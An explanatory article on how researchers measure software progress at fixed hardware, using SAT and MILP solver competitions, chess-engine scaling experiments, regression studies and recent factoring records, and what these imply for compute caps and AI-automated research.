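# Algorithmic progress at fixed hardware: chess engines, SAT solvers and other computing domains

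## What it means to hold hardware fixed

Computer programs improve because engineers build faster machines and programmers write better software. Algorithmic progress at fixed hardware is the improvement that better software would have produced on unchanged machines. Researchers have measured it over several decades in chess programs, logic solvers and scheduling software. Their measurements now bear on how much AI could still improve if research labour became plentiful but nobody added more chips.

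Some people ask how much algorithms can improve on fixed hardware because they want to cap the hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban AI training above a set amount of computing. It would also restrict research, because better algorithms could keep making AI more capable under the cap. Others ask because AI has begun to do AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's present chips could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs.

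### Software progress and the speedup factor

Software progress is improvement in what a program achieves on the same hardware. Turned round, it is the fall in the computing a program needs for the same result, and the size of that fall is the speedup factor. If an old program takes 50 minutes to find the best timetable for a school and a newer one takes one minute on the same computer, the speedup factor is 50. In symbols,

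$$S(p) = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(p)}{C_{\text{new}}(p)}$$

where $C(p)$ is the computing that each program needs to reach performance $p$. The factor can change with $p$, which causes a good deal of trouble further on.

An essay in the research group Epoch AI's newsletter applies the same ratio to training AI models, and counts both better algorithms and better training data as software improvements. Multiplying the ratio by the amount of computing used gives what AI researchers call effective compute. A developer whose software is four times as efficient as last year's can use the same chips to train a model that would have needed four times as many chips with last year's software.

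Comparing algorithms at fixed hardware requires a measure of performance. One common measure for language models is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A speedup factor measured at equal loss therefore misses any gains from that second stage.

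### SAT, linear programming and chess ratings

Older fields, such as SAT solving, have cleaner measures of progress. SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. For example, "(a or b) and (not a or not b)" is true when a is true and b is false, but no assignment works once the clauses "(a or not b)" and "(not a or b)" are added. Two variables give only four cases, which are easy to check by hand, but each extra variable doubles the number of cases.

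Linear programming (LP) means choosing quantities to maximize or minimize a weighted total, subject to limits on other weighted totals. For example, a bakery might use LP to decide how much bread and cake to make with its flour and oven hours. In mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send out or warehouses to open. This makes the problem much harder, because rounding the LP answer may break a limit or miss the best plan. A MILP solver therefore has to search among combinations, usually solving many LPs along the way.

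For SAT, LP and MILP the natural measure is the time to an answer, or the number of test problems solved within a time limit. Chess has no such finishing line. A chess program moves when its time is up, and a better one simply wins more often. Chess players use the Elo scale for this. The difference $d$ between two players' ratings predicts the stronger one's expected score per game, counting a win as one and a draw as a half:

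$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Equal players expect 0.5 each, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

Converting an Elo gain into a speedup factor requires knowing how many points the program would have gained from a doubling of its computing power. This number varies a lot. In the discussion under Christiano (2021), *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a commenter who was benchmarking engines put it at about 300 points per doubling with very little computing power, about 70 in the range where engines usually play, and about 30 after some ten doublings. A software gain of 210 points equals three doublings at the middle rate, a speedup factor of 8, and seven doublings at the lowest rate, a factor of 128.

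### Old and new software on old and new machines

The most direct way to separate the effects of software and hardware is a version-swap experiment, in which researchers run an old program and a new one on both an old computer and a new one. The difference between the old program on the old computer and the new program on the new computer is the total change. Comparing each of the other two runs with the old program on the old computer shows the effect of changing only the software or only the hardware.

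Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this with several SAT solvers and two computers, one from 1999 and one from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 formulas. One pair of solvers is enough to show how the comparison works:

| Formulas solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |

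On the old computer, the newer solver solves 61 more formulas than the old one. Keeping the old solver and changing the computer adds 56. Changing both adds 153, which is 36 more than the two separate gains combined.

Some of those 36 may come from newer software making better use of newer machines, but a count of solved problems can't show how many, since it also depends on how many of the 200 formulas happen to lie just beyond a solver's reach. Measuring a speedup factor would require a different run that gives the old solver more and more time until it catches up. Even that wouldn't fully separate software from hardware, because, as Fichte and colleagues point out, programmers exploit features of new chips and chip designers can respond to what modern algorithms demand.

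### Old tasks, new tasks

Programmers write for the machines they have, so part of a newer program's advantage may come from methods that help only on more powerful computers. This part is called adaptation to hardware. Christiano proposed two chess matches that would reveal it. One reduces the new engine's computing until it only just beats the old engine on the old machine. The other increases the old engine's computing until it can beat the new engine on the new machine.

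The first match yields the old-task measure: how much less computing new software needs to reach the old level of performance. The second yields the new-task measure: how much more computing old software would need to reach the new level. Christiano's invented results were 1% of the old hardware for the first match and 10,000 times the new hardware for the second, so speedup factors of 100 and 10,000 for the same two programs. Suppose also that the new machine is 1,000 times as powerful as the old one, and that the factor grows smoothly in between:

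| Computing the new program gets | Computing the old program needs to match it | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the old machine | 1 old machine | 100 (old-task measure) |
| 1 old machine | about 630 old machines | about 630 |
| 1,000 old machines (the new machine) | 10 million old machines | 10,000 (new-task measure) |

For these programs, it would be true to say either that chess software improved ten-thousandfold or that it improved a hundredfold.

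The middle row, where performance rises on the same machine, is the relevant one for a world without new hardware. The new-task measure would overstate progress in such a world because it includes gains that were possible only on the larger machine. The old-task measure would probably understate it, since it runs the new program on a hundredth of the computing that would be available. Christiano adds that the old-task measure also understates progress if programmers have stopped working on the old task, as they mostly do once everyone owns a faster computer.

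Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, makes the corresponding argument about AI training, again with made-up numbers. A company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 arithmetic operations and its 2026 model with three times as many. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, which gives a speedup factor of about 3. If the company instead used the 2026 methods with only the 2025 amount of computing, the 2025 methods could match the resulting model with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so the factor at fixed hardware is 2.5. The correction is small because computing grew only threefold between the two models. In the chess example it grew a thousandfold, and the new-task figure was about 16 times too high. The size of the correction therefore depends heavily on how far apart in computing power a study's old and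 new machines are.

### Counting progress in doublings

Hardware and software gains multiply, so on a linear scale, software's share of total progress depends on which gain is counted first. For example, if software has become 32 times as efficient and machines 8 times as fast, the combined gain is a factor of 256. If hardware is counted first, it raises performance from 1 to 8, and software then raises it from 8 to 256, which is 97% of the total increase. If software is counted first, it raises performance from 1 to 32, which is 12% of the increase.

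Counting in doublings removes the problem. Thirty-two is five doublings and eight is three, in whichever order they come, so software accounts for five doublings out of eight, or 62.5%. In general, with $S$ for the software factor and $H$ for the hardware factor, the software share is

$$\frac{\log S}{\log S + \log H}$$

and any base of logarithm gives the same answer.

Even with logarithms, software's share of progress depends on whether it is measured on old or new tasks. With the invented chess figures and a machine 1,000 times as powerful, the share is 40% on old tasks and 57% on new ones. A share of 60% also doesn't mean that software would have produced 60% of the progress if hardware hadn't improved, because programmers might have found less without the better machines to work on.

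### The computing that goes into making a program

Version-swap experiments fix the machine that runs the finished program, but not development compute, the computing that programmers used to find and test their improvements. A modern chess engine running on a 1990s computer still benefits from what its makers learned on far larger machines. Christiano worried about this with endgame tables, opening books and rules of thumb that a program had learned from enormous numbers of games. Where these took more computing than the old engine's makers could have obtained, he preferred to leave them out, or at least to measure their influence, because they could make human research look more productive than it was. Most of the historical records likewise show how well new software runs on an old machine, but not whether anyone could have developed it using only old machines.

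AI development uses a lot of computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around 5 billion dollars on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's 8.9 billion dollar computing bill for the first half of 2026.

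A frozen compute stock means a fixed total of hardware for research, training and running AI. If the new researchers are AI systems, they have to run on that hardware too. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* models this as $E = cA$, where research effort $E$ is the stock of computing $c$ times the efficiency of the software $A$. Doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice the research workforce, which can then look for the next doubling. Whether that loop speeds up or dies away depends on how much software efficiency each doubling of research effort produces.

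The same article warns that the formula counts only thinking. If experiments need as much machine time as before, the extra researchers will have to wait for it. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula that includes both labour and computing. The pace of software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. Ten times the labour with unchanged research computing would then make progress about 3.5 times as fast, compared with ten times as fast if both increased tenfold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the much more pessimistic assumption that algorithmic progress is a spillover from investment in computing, which rules out a runaway acceleration from software alone.

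Proposals to limit AI rarely freeze the whole stock of hardware. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations but let existing models keep running. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects that a cap on training alone would not pause AI, because data and algorithms would keep improving. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting development compute directly. In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing used to make AI more capable from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. The company could still buy more chips, because the limit applies only to that share.

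## Competition results and record lists

A version-swap experiment needs old programs and old computers in working order, and few people have kept both. Competition results, rating lists and world records are easier to find, and some go back to the 1950s. But new entries usually combined newer software with a newer machine, so anyone using these records has to estimate how much of the improvement came from the machine.

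Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated algorithmic progress in SAT, board games, factoring, physics simulation, optimization and machine learning. Her basic method was to subtract the approximate contribution of hardware from the total progress in a field. Where she didn't know which computers the programs had run on, she could often assume they were the best computers of the time. She had little data on how many people had worked on the programs, so her figures mostly describe the pace of progress and can't be used to work out how much progress a year of research produced.

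| Field | Pace of progress | Hardware's part |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 50 Elo a year over four decades | about half, from very noisy estimates |
| Go | about one stone a year over three decades | about half |
| Physics simulations | varied | about half |
| Factoring | record up 5.5 digits a year over two decades | unclear |
| SAT competitions | 5–15% a year | small, since the contests used similar machines |
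| MILP | speed of some solvers doubled every year | none, since the tests used modern machines throughout |

In Go, two players are one stone apart in strength if giving the weaker player one extra stone at the start makes the game even. In machine learning, Grace found that gains in percentage accuracy diminished steeply, and these gains don't translate into a speedup factor.

Overall, she judged that software gains had been 50–100% as large as hardware gains, or a third to a half of the total. AI Impacts repeated the estimate "with low confidence" in its 2017 reference page *Trends in algorithmic progress*, without having recently examined the question itself.

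### Subtracting hardware from chess and Go ratings

To subtract hardware's contribution to a chess rating, Grace needed to know how many Elo points a faster computer adds. In the 1970s the programmer Ken Thompson played versions of his chess program Belle against each other to isolate the effect of speed. Each extra level of search added about 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. One more level takes about six times the speed, so doubling the speed added nearly 80 points in that range.

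Later evidence suggested a smaller gain from doubling processor speed. In 2008 a Swedish rating list moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average rating rose by 120 points. After allowing for the extra cores and the new operating system, Grace attributed only 0 to 30 of those points to the doubling of speed, compared with the 60 usually cited on chess forums.

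The estimate of hardware's share depends heavily on how many rating points each doubling of computer speed adds. If speed doubles every two years, hardware accounts for 30 of the 50 points that chess programs gained each year (60%) at 60 points per doubling, but only 15 (30%) at 30 points per doubling. "About half" is therefore a reasonable middle value with a wide margin.

Grace's data on Go came from the years before neural networks dominated the game. A program running six times as fast gained about 260 Elo points at middle levels of play, or roughly 100 per doubling of speed, and considerably less at higher levels. These gains were again consistent with hardware contributing about half of the progress.

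### SAT competitions from 2007 to 2011

Measuring progress from the SAT competition takes much less guesswork, because its organizers run all the programs on the same machines and publish each program's time on each formula. Grace compared the contests of 2007, 2009 and 2011, which used 1,294 formulas that came from industry or were made by hand. Of these, 189 appeared in two consecutive contests and could be solved by at least one program. For each, she divided the fastest time in the later contest by the fastest time in the earlier one.

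| | 2007–2009 | 2009–2011 | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of formulas | 138 | 51 | 189 |
| Average ratio of later to earlier time | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Time saved per year, all formulas | 13% | 36% | 19% |
| Formulas that first took under 1 second | 8% | 21% | 9% |
| Formulas that first took 1–100 seconds | 12% | 21% | 14% |
| Formulas that first took over 100 seconds | 16% | 43% | 24% |

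Saving 19% of the time each year means a speedup of about 1.24 times a year, or a doubling roughly every three years. The ratios for individual formulas were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and a few formulas took two to ten times longer in the later contest.

The jump from 13% to 36% is hard to explain. The contests of 2007 and 2009 used identical hardware, but the 2011 machines had newer processors with a slightly lower clock speed, four times the cache and sixteen times the memory. Grace thought this change was probably too small to account for the jump. The formulas in the second period were also harder on average, but the savings grew within every band of difficulty.

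Progress on random formulas also accelerated. Each contest included new ones drawn from the same distributions. At the 25th percentile of solving time, the time saved rose from 6% a year in the first period to 31% in the second. At the 75th percentile, it rose from 23% to 45%. Programmers could not have tuned their solvers to these formulas in advance, so familiarity with old test problems cannot fully explain the acceleration. The change of hardware affected both sets, however, so 13% is the safer figure for progress on fixed hardware.

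Grace's summary range of 5–15% a year is lower than most of these results. Measuring speed gained instead of time saved widens the gap, since 19% less time means 24% more speed. The range includes two of the 2007–2009 figures, the 13% for reused formulas and the 6% for the quicker random ones, but not the 23% for the slower random ones. Her tables deserve more weight than the summary because they come directly from the competition times.

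Solvers sped up more on the harder formulas, which suggests that progress on any one problem slows as the problem becomes easy, but some of this pattern could be luck. Suppose solvers don't improve at all, and each formula takes either one second or three, at random and with equal likelihood. Whatever a formula's time in the first contest, it will take two seconds on average in the next. Formulas classed as easy by their first time will then seem to get slower, and those classed as hard will seem to get faster.

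The same kind of luck distorts the overall average. In this example the ratio of later to earlier time averages 1.33, as if solvers had become a third slower. Grace noticed this second effect and concluded that her figures understate the real rate of progress. She also had to exclude from the averages any formula that no program solved in the earlier contest, and some of the largest gains may have been on those formulas.

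### Fields that people choose because they improved

A list of solving times compiled by João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, includes much larger gains. One formula took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of about 16,000 times. Solving speed on the 189 competition formulas improved by a factor of about 1.5 over two years. Marques-Silva had picked his examples to illustrate how fast SAT solvers had progressed, and it is unclear what hardware he used. Even so, one formula on his list took more than 3,000 seconds in 2001.

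Grace warned that whole fields can enter a survey because their algorithms have improved a lot, since people write about such algorithms and some have a reason to emphasize the improvement. Her physics simulations came from sources that had selected them to show gains from software, so a typical simulation may owe less to software than the half she reported. MILP also attracted attention partly because its solvers had become so much faster. She therefore trusted competitions more than retrospective accounts, and trusted results more when the problem had been singled out before the progress happened.

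Over ten years, the competition rate for SAT compounds to about a 9-fold improvement, and yearly doubling in MILP compounds to about a 1,000-fold improvement. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years improves 32-fold over the same period. Measured in doublings, software progress was about 60% as large as hardware progress in SAT and twice as large in MILP. A survey's overall figure therefore depends heavily on how many slower-improving fields like SAT and faster-improving fields like MILP it includes.

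Competitions only partly solve this problem, because programmers work towards whatever the contest measures. Grace expected performance on well-defined measures to improve faster than the qualities people care about. For example, it is easier to track how well a program transcribes speech under set conditions than the range of conditions in which it works.

### Regressions on computing power

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) attributes a much larger role to hardware. Thompson, Ge and Manso collected data on the performance of computer systems in five fields and the computing power used for each result, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

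| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained by computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo | 49% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18–22 | about a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

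The last column gives $R^2$, which is 100% when every point lies exactly on the line. Thompson and his co-authors concluded that in most of these fields computing power mattered at least as much as everything else combined. In chess, computing power explained 88% of the variation, leaving 12% for algorithms and any other causes.

But $R^2$ can't separate two causes that rise together. Let $h$ be the logarithm of computing power and $s$ the logarithm of software efficiency. Doubling either one has the same effect on performance $P$, so

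$$P = a(h + s)$$

plus a constant. If both grow at steady rates, then $s = kh$ for some fixed $k$, apart from another constant, and

$$P = a(1 + k)h$$

All the points now lie on a straight line, so $R^2$ is 100% however much software contributed. Suppose that a tenfold increase in computing adds 121 Elo points and that software improvements over the same period add another 121. The regression will give 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing, although software produced half of the gain.

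Grace had criticized a similar inference about chess. David Levy and Monty Newborn supported their figure of 200 rating points per level of search by noting that the best programs gained about that much for each level that faster hardware added between 1978 and 1989. She objected that this inference assumes chess software made roughly no progress in those eleven years.

An independent estimate of the value of faster hardware avoids the problem. In Thompson and colleagues' data, chess programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year while their computing power grew by 38% a year. Grace reports rules of thumb from chess forums that doubling a processor's speed adds 60 points and doubling the number of processors adds 40. Growth of 38% a year would therefore add about 28 points a year by the first rule and 19 by the second, so hardware accounts for roughly half to three quarters of the progress. This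 range is closer to Grace's estimate than 88% is.

The two methods also treat adaptation to hardware differently. Suppose a faster computer makes a new search method worthwhile. Subtraction removes only the gain that a given program would get from the faster computer, so it counts the new method's benefit as software progress. A regression attributes that benefit to computing power, because it appears only when computing power is high. Thompson and his co-authors acknowledge this for weather forecasting, where they attribute the improvement to computing power together with the algorithms needed to use it.

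They defend their causal reading by pointing to experiments within the fields. Weather forecasters, for instance, can run a one-hour calculation for two hours to test whether a computer twice as fast would improve the forecast. The owners of these systems have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computing, which they would hardly have done if it didn't help. Both points are good evidence that more computing improves results, but they don't show how much of the past improvement came from computing, because better software would have improved results as well.

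Fields also differ in how closely improvements in algorithms tracked growth in computing power. Go programs improved sharply after 2006, when programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many games from it at random. Sudden advances like this weaken the relationship between computing power and performance, and may be one reason computing power explains only 49% of the variation in Go performance.

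For protein folding, the researchers reviewed around 200 papers and found usable computing figures for only five systems. Two of these were DeepMind's AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, which combined new designs with a lot of computing, and five data points are far too few to separate the effects of the two. The oil regression avoids the problem of shared trends because the researchers first removed the steady change over time from BP's success rate. But it covers only BP. They had planned to study four companies but dropped two for lack of data and a third because they didn't trust its data.

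### Factoring records up to 2026

Factoring means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on factoring being difficult. In 1991 the company behind RSA published a list of challenge numbers, each the product of two secret primes. Some are named for their length in decimal digits, such as RSA-250, and others for their length in binary digits, such as RSA-896, which has 270 decimal digits.

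Record-setters have long used the number field sieve, an algorithm that looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number being factored. For 77, the squares 81 and 4 work, since 9² − 2² = (9 − 2)(9 + 2) = 7 × 11. For a number with hundreds of digits, the program first collects billions of simpler relations between numbers (a stage called sieving), then uses linear algebra to combine them into suitable squares.

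Grace's rate of 5.5 digits a year did not last. The factoring record was 232 digits in December 2009, according to *RSA-240 Factored* (2019), and 250 in early 2020, a gain of less than two digits a year. In September 2026 it rose by 20 digits within three weeks. A record list changes only when somebody pays for a large calculation, so it is a poor guide to the pace of software progress over short periods.

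*New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reports that the 2020 calculation used 2,700 years of processor-core time on tens of thousands of machines. Hall's *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* reports that Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the team, expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much. That would be around 8,100 core-years with the same software and processors.

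Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026 using about 4,900 days (13.4 years) of computing time on GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the cost at about 414,000 dollars. Lu moved the heaviest stages of CADO-NFS, the open-source program behind the 2019 record, to GPUs, and AI coding agents helped write and tune the code. He used no new algorithm. Sieving took 3,813 of the GPU-days, and Lu estimated that he had made this stage about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known work.

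Sixteen days later the record was broken again. Weis (2026) reports in *RSA-896* that he factored that number with Anthropic's model Claude. He had used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* Ivezic (2026) notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the GPUs were otherwise idle. Weis needed about 2.2 times as much GPU time as Lu for a number ten digits longer. If ten more digits again triple the work, his run was somewhat more efficient than Lu's, unless his GPUs were faster.

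None of the jump in 2026 came from better mathematics. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA, calls the year's records "faster engineering, not a math break". It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the code and how much from the chips. Thomé estimates that each GPU-year in Lu's run replaced about 600 core-years, but a GPU is much more powerful than a single processor core. Lu's tenfold saving is in money, so it also reflects both better code and cheaper computing. Separating the two would require running older GPU code on Lu's machines.

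The choice of algorithm can still matter a great deal. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* runs the quadratic sieve, which record-setters used before the number field sieve, entirely on GPUs. In July 2026 it factored a 155-digit number using more than a million GPU cores. Others had factored the same number in 1999 with the number field sieve on computers of that time.

Whether Lu's and Weis's work counts as software progress depends on which hardware is held fixed. Their GPU code would be useless on the processors that factored RSA-250, but it makes GPUs that someone already owns far better at factoring.

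## Chess engines moved between old and new computers

Chess is well suited to version-swap experiments. Many old chess programs, or engines, still run, and limiting how many positions an engine may examine before each move has much the same effect as moving it to an older computer. A few enthusiasts have compared old and new engines this way, mostly using Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers.

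### How an engine chooses a move

An engine tries its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, then estimates who stands better in each position it reaches. It works back from these estimates to choose a move, on the assumption that each side always picks the move that is best for itself. Programmers call this minimax search. The engine searches one half-move deep, then two, then three, until its time runs out.

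With 30 legal moves in each position, looking eight half-moves ahead means examining 30⁸, or about 656 billion, positions. The developers' *Stockfish FAQ* puts the practical limit of plain minimax at eight to ten half-moves, even for a program that evaluates millions of positions a second.

Chess engines search deeper by skipping most of the tree of possible moves. Alpha-beta search drops a move as soon as one reply makes it worse than a move already found, which never changes the result. Pruning is riskier because it drops moves that only look poor. Engines also search doubtful moves less deeply and important ones, such as checks, more deeply. At a depth of 50 half-moves, Stockfish 15.1 searches only about 1.5 moves at each step. This gives 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million, positions, a thousandth of the number plain minimax searches to reach a depth of eight. This selective search sometimes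 makes Stockfish miss a short checkmate that plain minimax would have found.

Much of Stockfish's progress has come from this selective search. *Useful data*, a page from the project's wiki, reports that Stockfish 10 examines about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49. The speedup is less than 338-fold because Stockfish 17 leaves out more when it searches to that depth.

The other part that improved is evaluation, the estimate at the end of each line. Until 2020 Stockfish calculated it from chess concepts that experts had written into the program and tuned by testing. Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation* explains that in August 2020 the developers added a small neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. This kind of network, called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.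 A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. Switching off this shortcut in a later version cut the engine's speed by 46% and its strength by about 68 Elo points.

Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that with NNUE, its new evaluation, Stockfish examined half as many positions per second but gained about 100 Elo points. In *time odds matches* (2021), on the website of the chess program Rebel, halving the thinking time of Stockfish 11, the last version before NNUE, weakened it by 54 to 88 points. NNUE would therefore probably have added more than 150 points if it had not slowed the engine.

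### Stockfish 8 at the speed of older computers

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how old a computer could be and still beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997. Hardware overhang means that computers are already fast enough for a task but the software isn't good enough yet. Hippke limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, released in 2016, could search. He found that the program would have reached Kasparov's level on a 486 desktop computer from 1994. He put the newer software's advantage at slightly more than ten years, or 100 to 1,000 times as much computing.

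In July 2021 Hippke repeated the experiment and published the details in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. A rating list had rated Stockfish 8 at 3,302 when it could search about 17.5 million positions per move. He matched the engine against a copy of itself with half as much computing, then halved the computing again, twelve times in all.

| Positions per move | Rating | Points lost in this halving |
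|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3,302 | |
| 8,738,000 | 3,288 | 14 |
| 4,369,000 | 3,268 | 20 |
| 2,185,000 | 3,240 | 28 |
| 1,092,000 | 3,205 | 35 |
| 546,000 | 3,097 | 108 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 67 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 175 |
| 34,000 | 2,716 | 86 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 2,238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 335 |

The engine lost 97 points in total over the first four halvings and 899 over the last four. Individual rows are unreliable. Hippke's first match had only 100 games, so chance alone could shift the result by about 30 points either way, even if four in five games were draws. He played up to 1,000 games per match in the slower half of the table, but the losses still vary irregularly from row to row.

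It isn't clear how much of the flattening at high speed comes from chess itself. Houdini 3, a 2013 engine, still gained 70 points per doubling at up to about 4 million positions per move, whereas Stockfish 8 fell below that rate at around 1 million. Programmers also tune engines for particular speeds. Hippke explained that competitions reward strength at many millions of positions per move, while developers test their changes in much faster games, at a few million. He thought nobody optimized engines for speeds below that. The steep losses at the bottom of the table may therefore be partly due to this lack of tuning.

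The rerun also changed the dates. In 2020 Hippke had converted the engine's speed into a general measure of processor speed and then into a year. In 2021 he instead used records of how many positions per second Stockfish had searched on old processors. With this method, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997 instead of 1994. The engines people were running on home computers reached it in about 2006, so the gap was about ten years, compared with the roughly 15 implied by his earlier chart.

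Even the revised date is rough. Hippke lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 that searched 6,200 positions a second. The games behind the 3,302 rating allowed 22.5 seconds per move, in which this processor would have searched about 140,000 positions. That corresponds to a rating near 2,980 in the table, above Kasparov's rating of about 2,850, which suggests a date of 1995 or earlier. Hippke allowed for an error of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to years, which is enough to explain the difference between the dates.

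He also ran Stockfish 8 without rewriting it for old processors, and thought this might have made it a few times slower still. A programmer in 1997 who knew how Stockfish worked could presumably have written a faster version for the machines of the time. On the other hand, the 2020 experiment gave the engine more memory than those machines had, though this probably matters less. In tests on the Stockfish wiki, cutting the memory for storing search results from 64 megabytes to one lowered Stockfish 15.1's rating by about 48 points in one-minute games.

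### The 1995 championship with 50 times less computing

Hippke's rerun was partly a response to a prize. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano had offered $10,000 for a clean version of his two matches between an old engine and a new one. When he learned of the 2020 experiment, he said he would probably award Hippke $1,000. To earn more, someone would have to run the match with extra computing for the old engine, publish the raw data and control for memory and endgame tables, which list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left.

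Christiano later used Hippke's results to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the program that won the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship. He estimated that a team with the newer software could have won with about a fiftieth of the computing the winner used, and that a team with the old software and modern hardware could have won while spending far less than a thousandth as much on computing. He concluded that hardware had mattered several times as much as software, even though investment in software had grown much faster.

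A 50-fold gain from software is 5.6 doublings, or one every three and a half years over about 20 years. A 1,000-fold gain from hardware is ten doublings, so software accounts for at most 36% of the total doublings. If the hardware gain was actually 100,000-fold, software's share is 25%.

Christiano chose Stockfish 8 because it predates NNUE. Programmers in 1995 could have run its search and evaluation formula but could hardly have trained a network on the scale of those in later versions. Endgame tables, another product of large computers, matter little. In the wiki's tests, tables for up to six pieces added about 16 points to Stockfish 11 and under 3 to Stockfish 15. Hippke estimated that the largest tables, which cover seven pieces and take up 140 terabytes, add about 50 points.

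The factor of 50 is smaller than Hippke's 100 to 1,000 for nearly the same software because Fritz played well below Kasparov's level. Hippke noticed that the newer program's advantage shrinks on very slow machines, where no algorithm can do much. He doubted that better software would ever gain more than a factor of 1,000 on a computer like the 486.

Christiano's conclusion reverses if the goal is the 2015 level of play instead of the 1995 level. Software then looks far more important than hardware, because practically no amount of extra computing could bring a 1995 program up to modern strength. He thought the factor of 50 was the more relevant figure for what would happen if one project suddenly gained 20 years of software progress. He added that the saving in computing would be much larger compared with Deep Blue, which IBM built from 30 processors and 480 special chess chips.

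### More time for the older engine

The opposite experiment, giving an old engine enough computing power to match a new one, is harder to run. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke first ran Rebel 6 against Stockfish 14 on the same modern computer. Rebel 6 came from a series that was among the strongest from 1980 to 2005, but Stockfish won all 1,000 games. This result shows that the gap is very large but not how large, because the Elo formula predicts a perfect score only for an infinite rating difference.

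Hippke then compared two engines that were closer in strength and found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same period, good desktop processors became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. Software therefore contributed five of the eight doublings, or 62.5%, and hardware contributed three.

Other testers have given older engines a fixed advantage in time or speed, without always looking for the point where the match would be even:

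| Older engine | Newer engine | Advantage of the older engine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Shredder 10 (2006) | Komodo 8 (2014) | 50 times | Newer engine won 5–1 |
| Fruit 2.1 (2005) | Stockfish (April 2020) | 1,000 times | Newer engine won easily |
| Houdini 6.03 | Stockfish 18 (2026) | 100 times | Newer engine won 65.5–34.5 |
| Stockfish 14 (2021) | Stockfish 17 (2024) | 6 times in ten-second games, 16 times in one-minute games | Even |

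The first match took place because two strong players had told a chess journalist that engines had improved only through faster computers. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, ran the newer engine on a smartphone and the older one on a desktop computer about 50 times as fast. He had to enter the moves by hand and stopped after six games, with the newer engine ahead 5–1. Some readers objected that a program from 2006 could not make full use of a processor from 2014. Even so, the score is hard to reconcile with the view that software hadn't improved at all.

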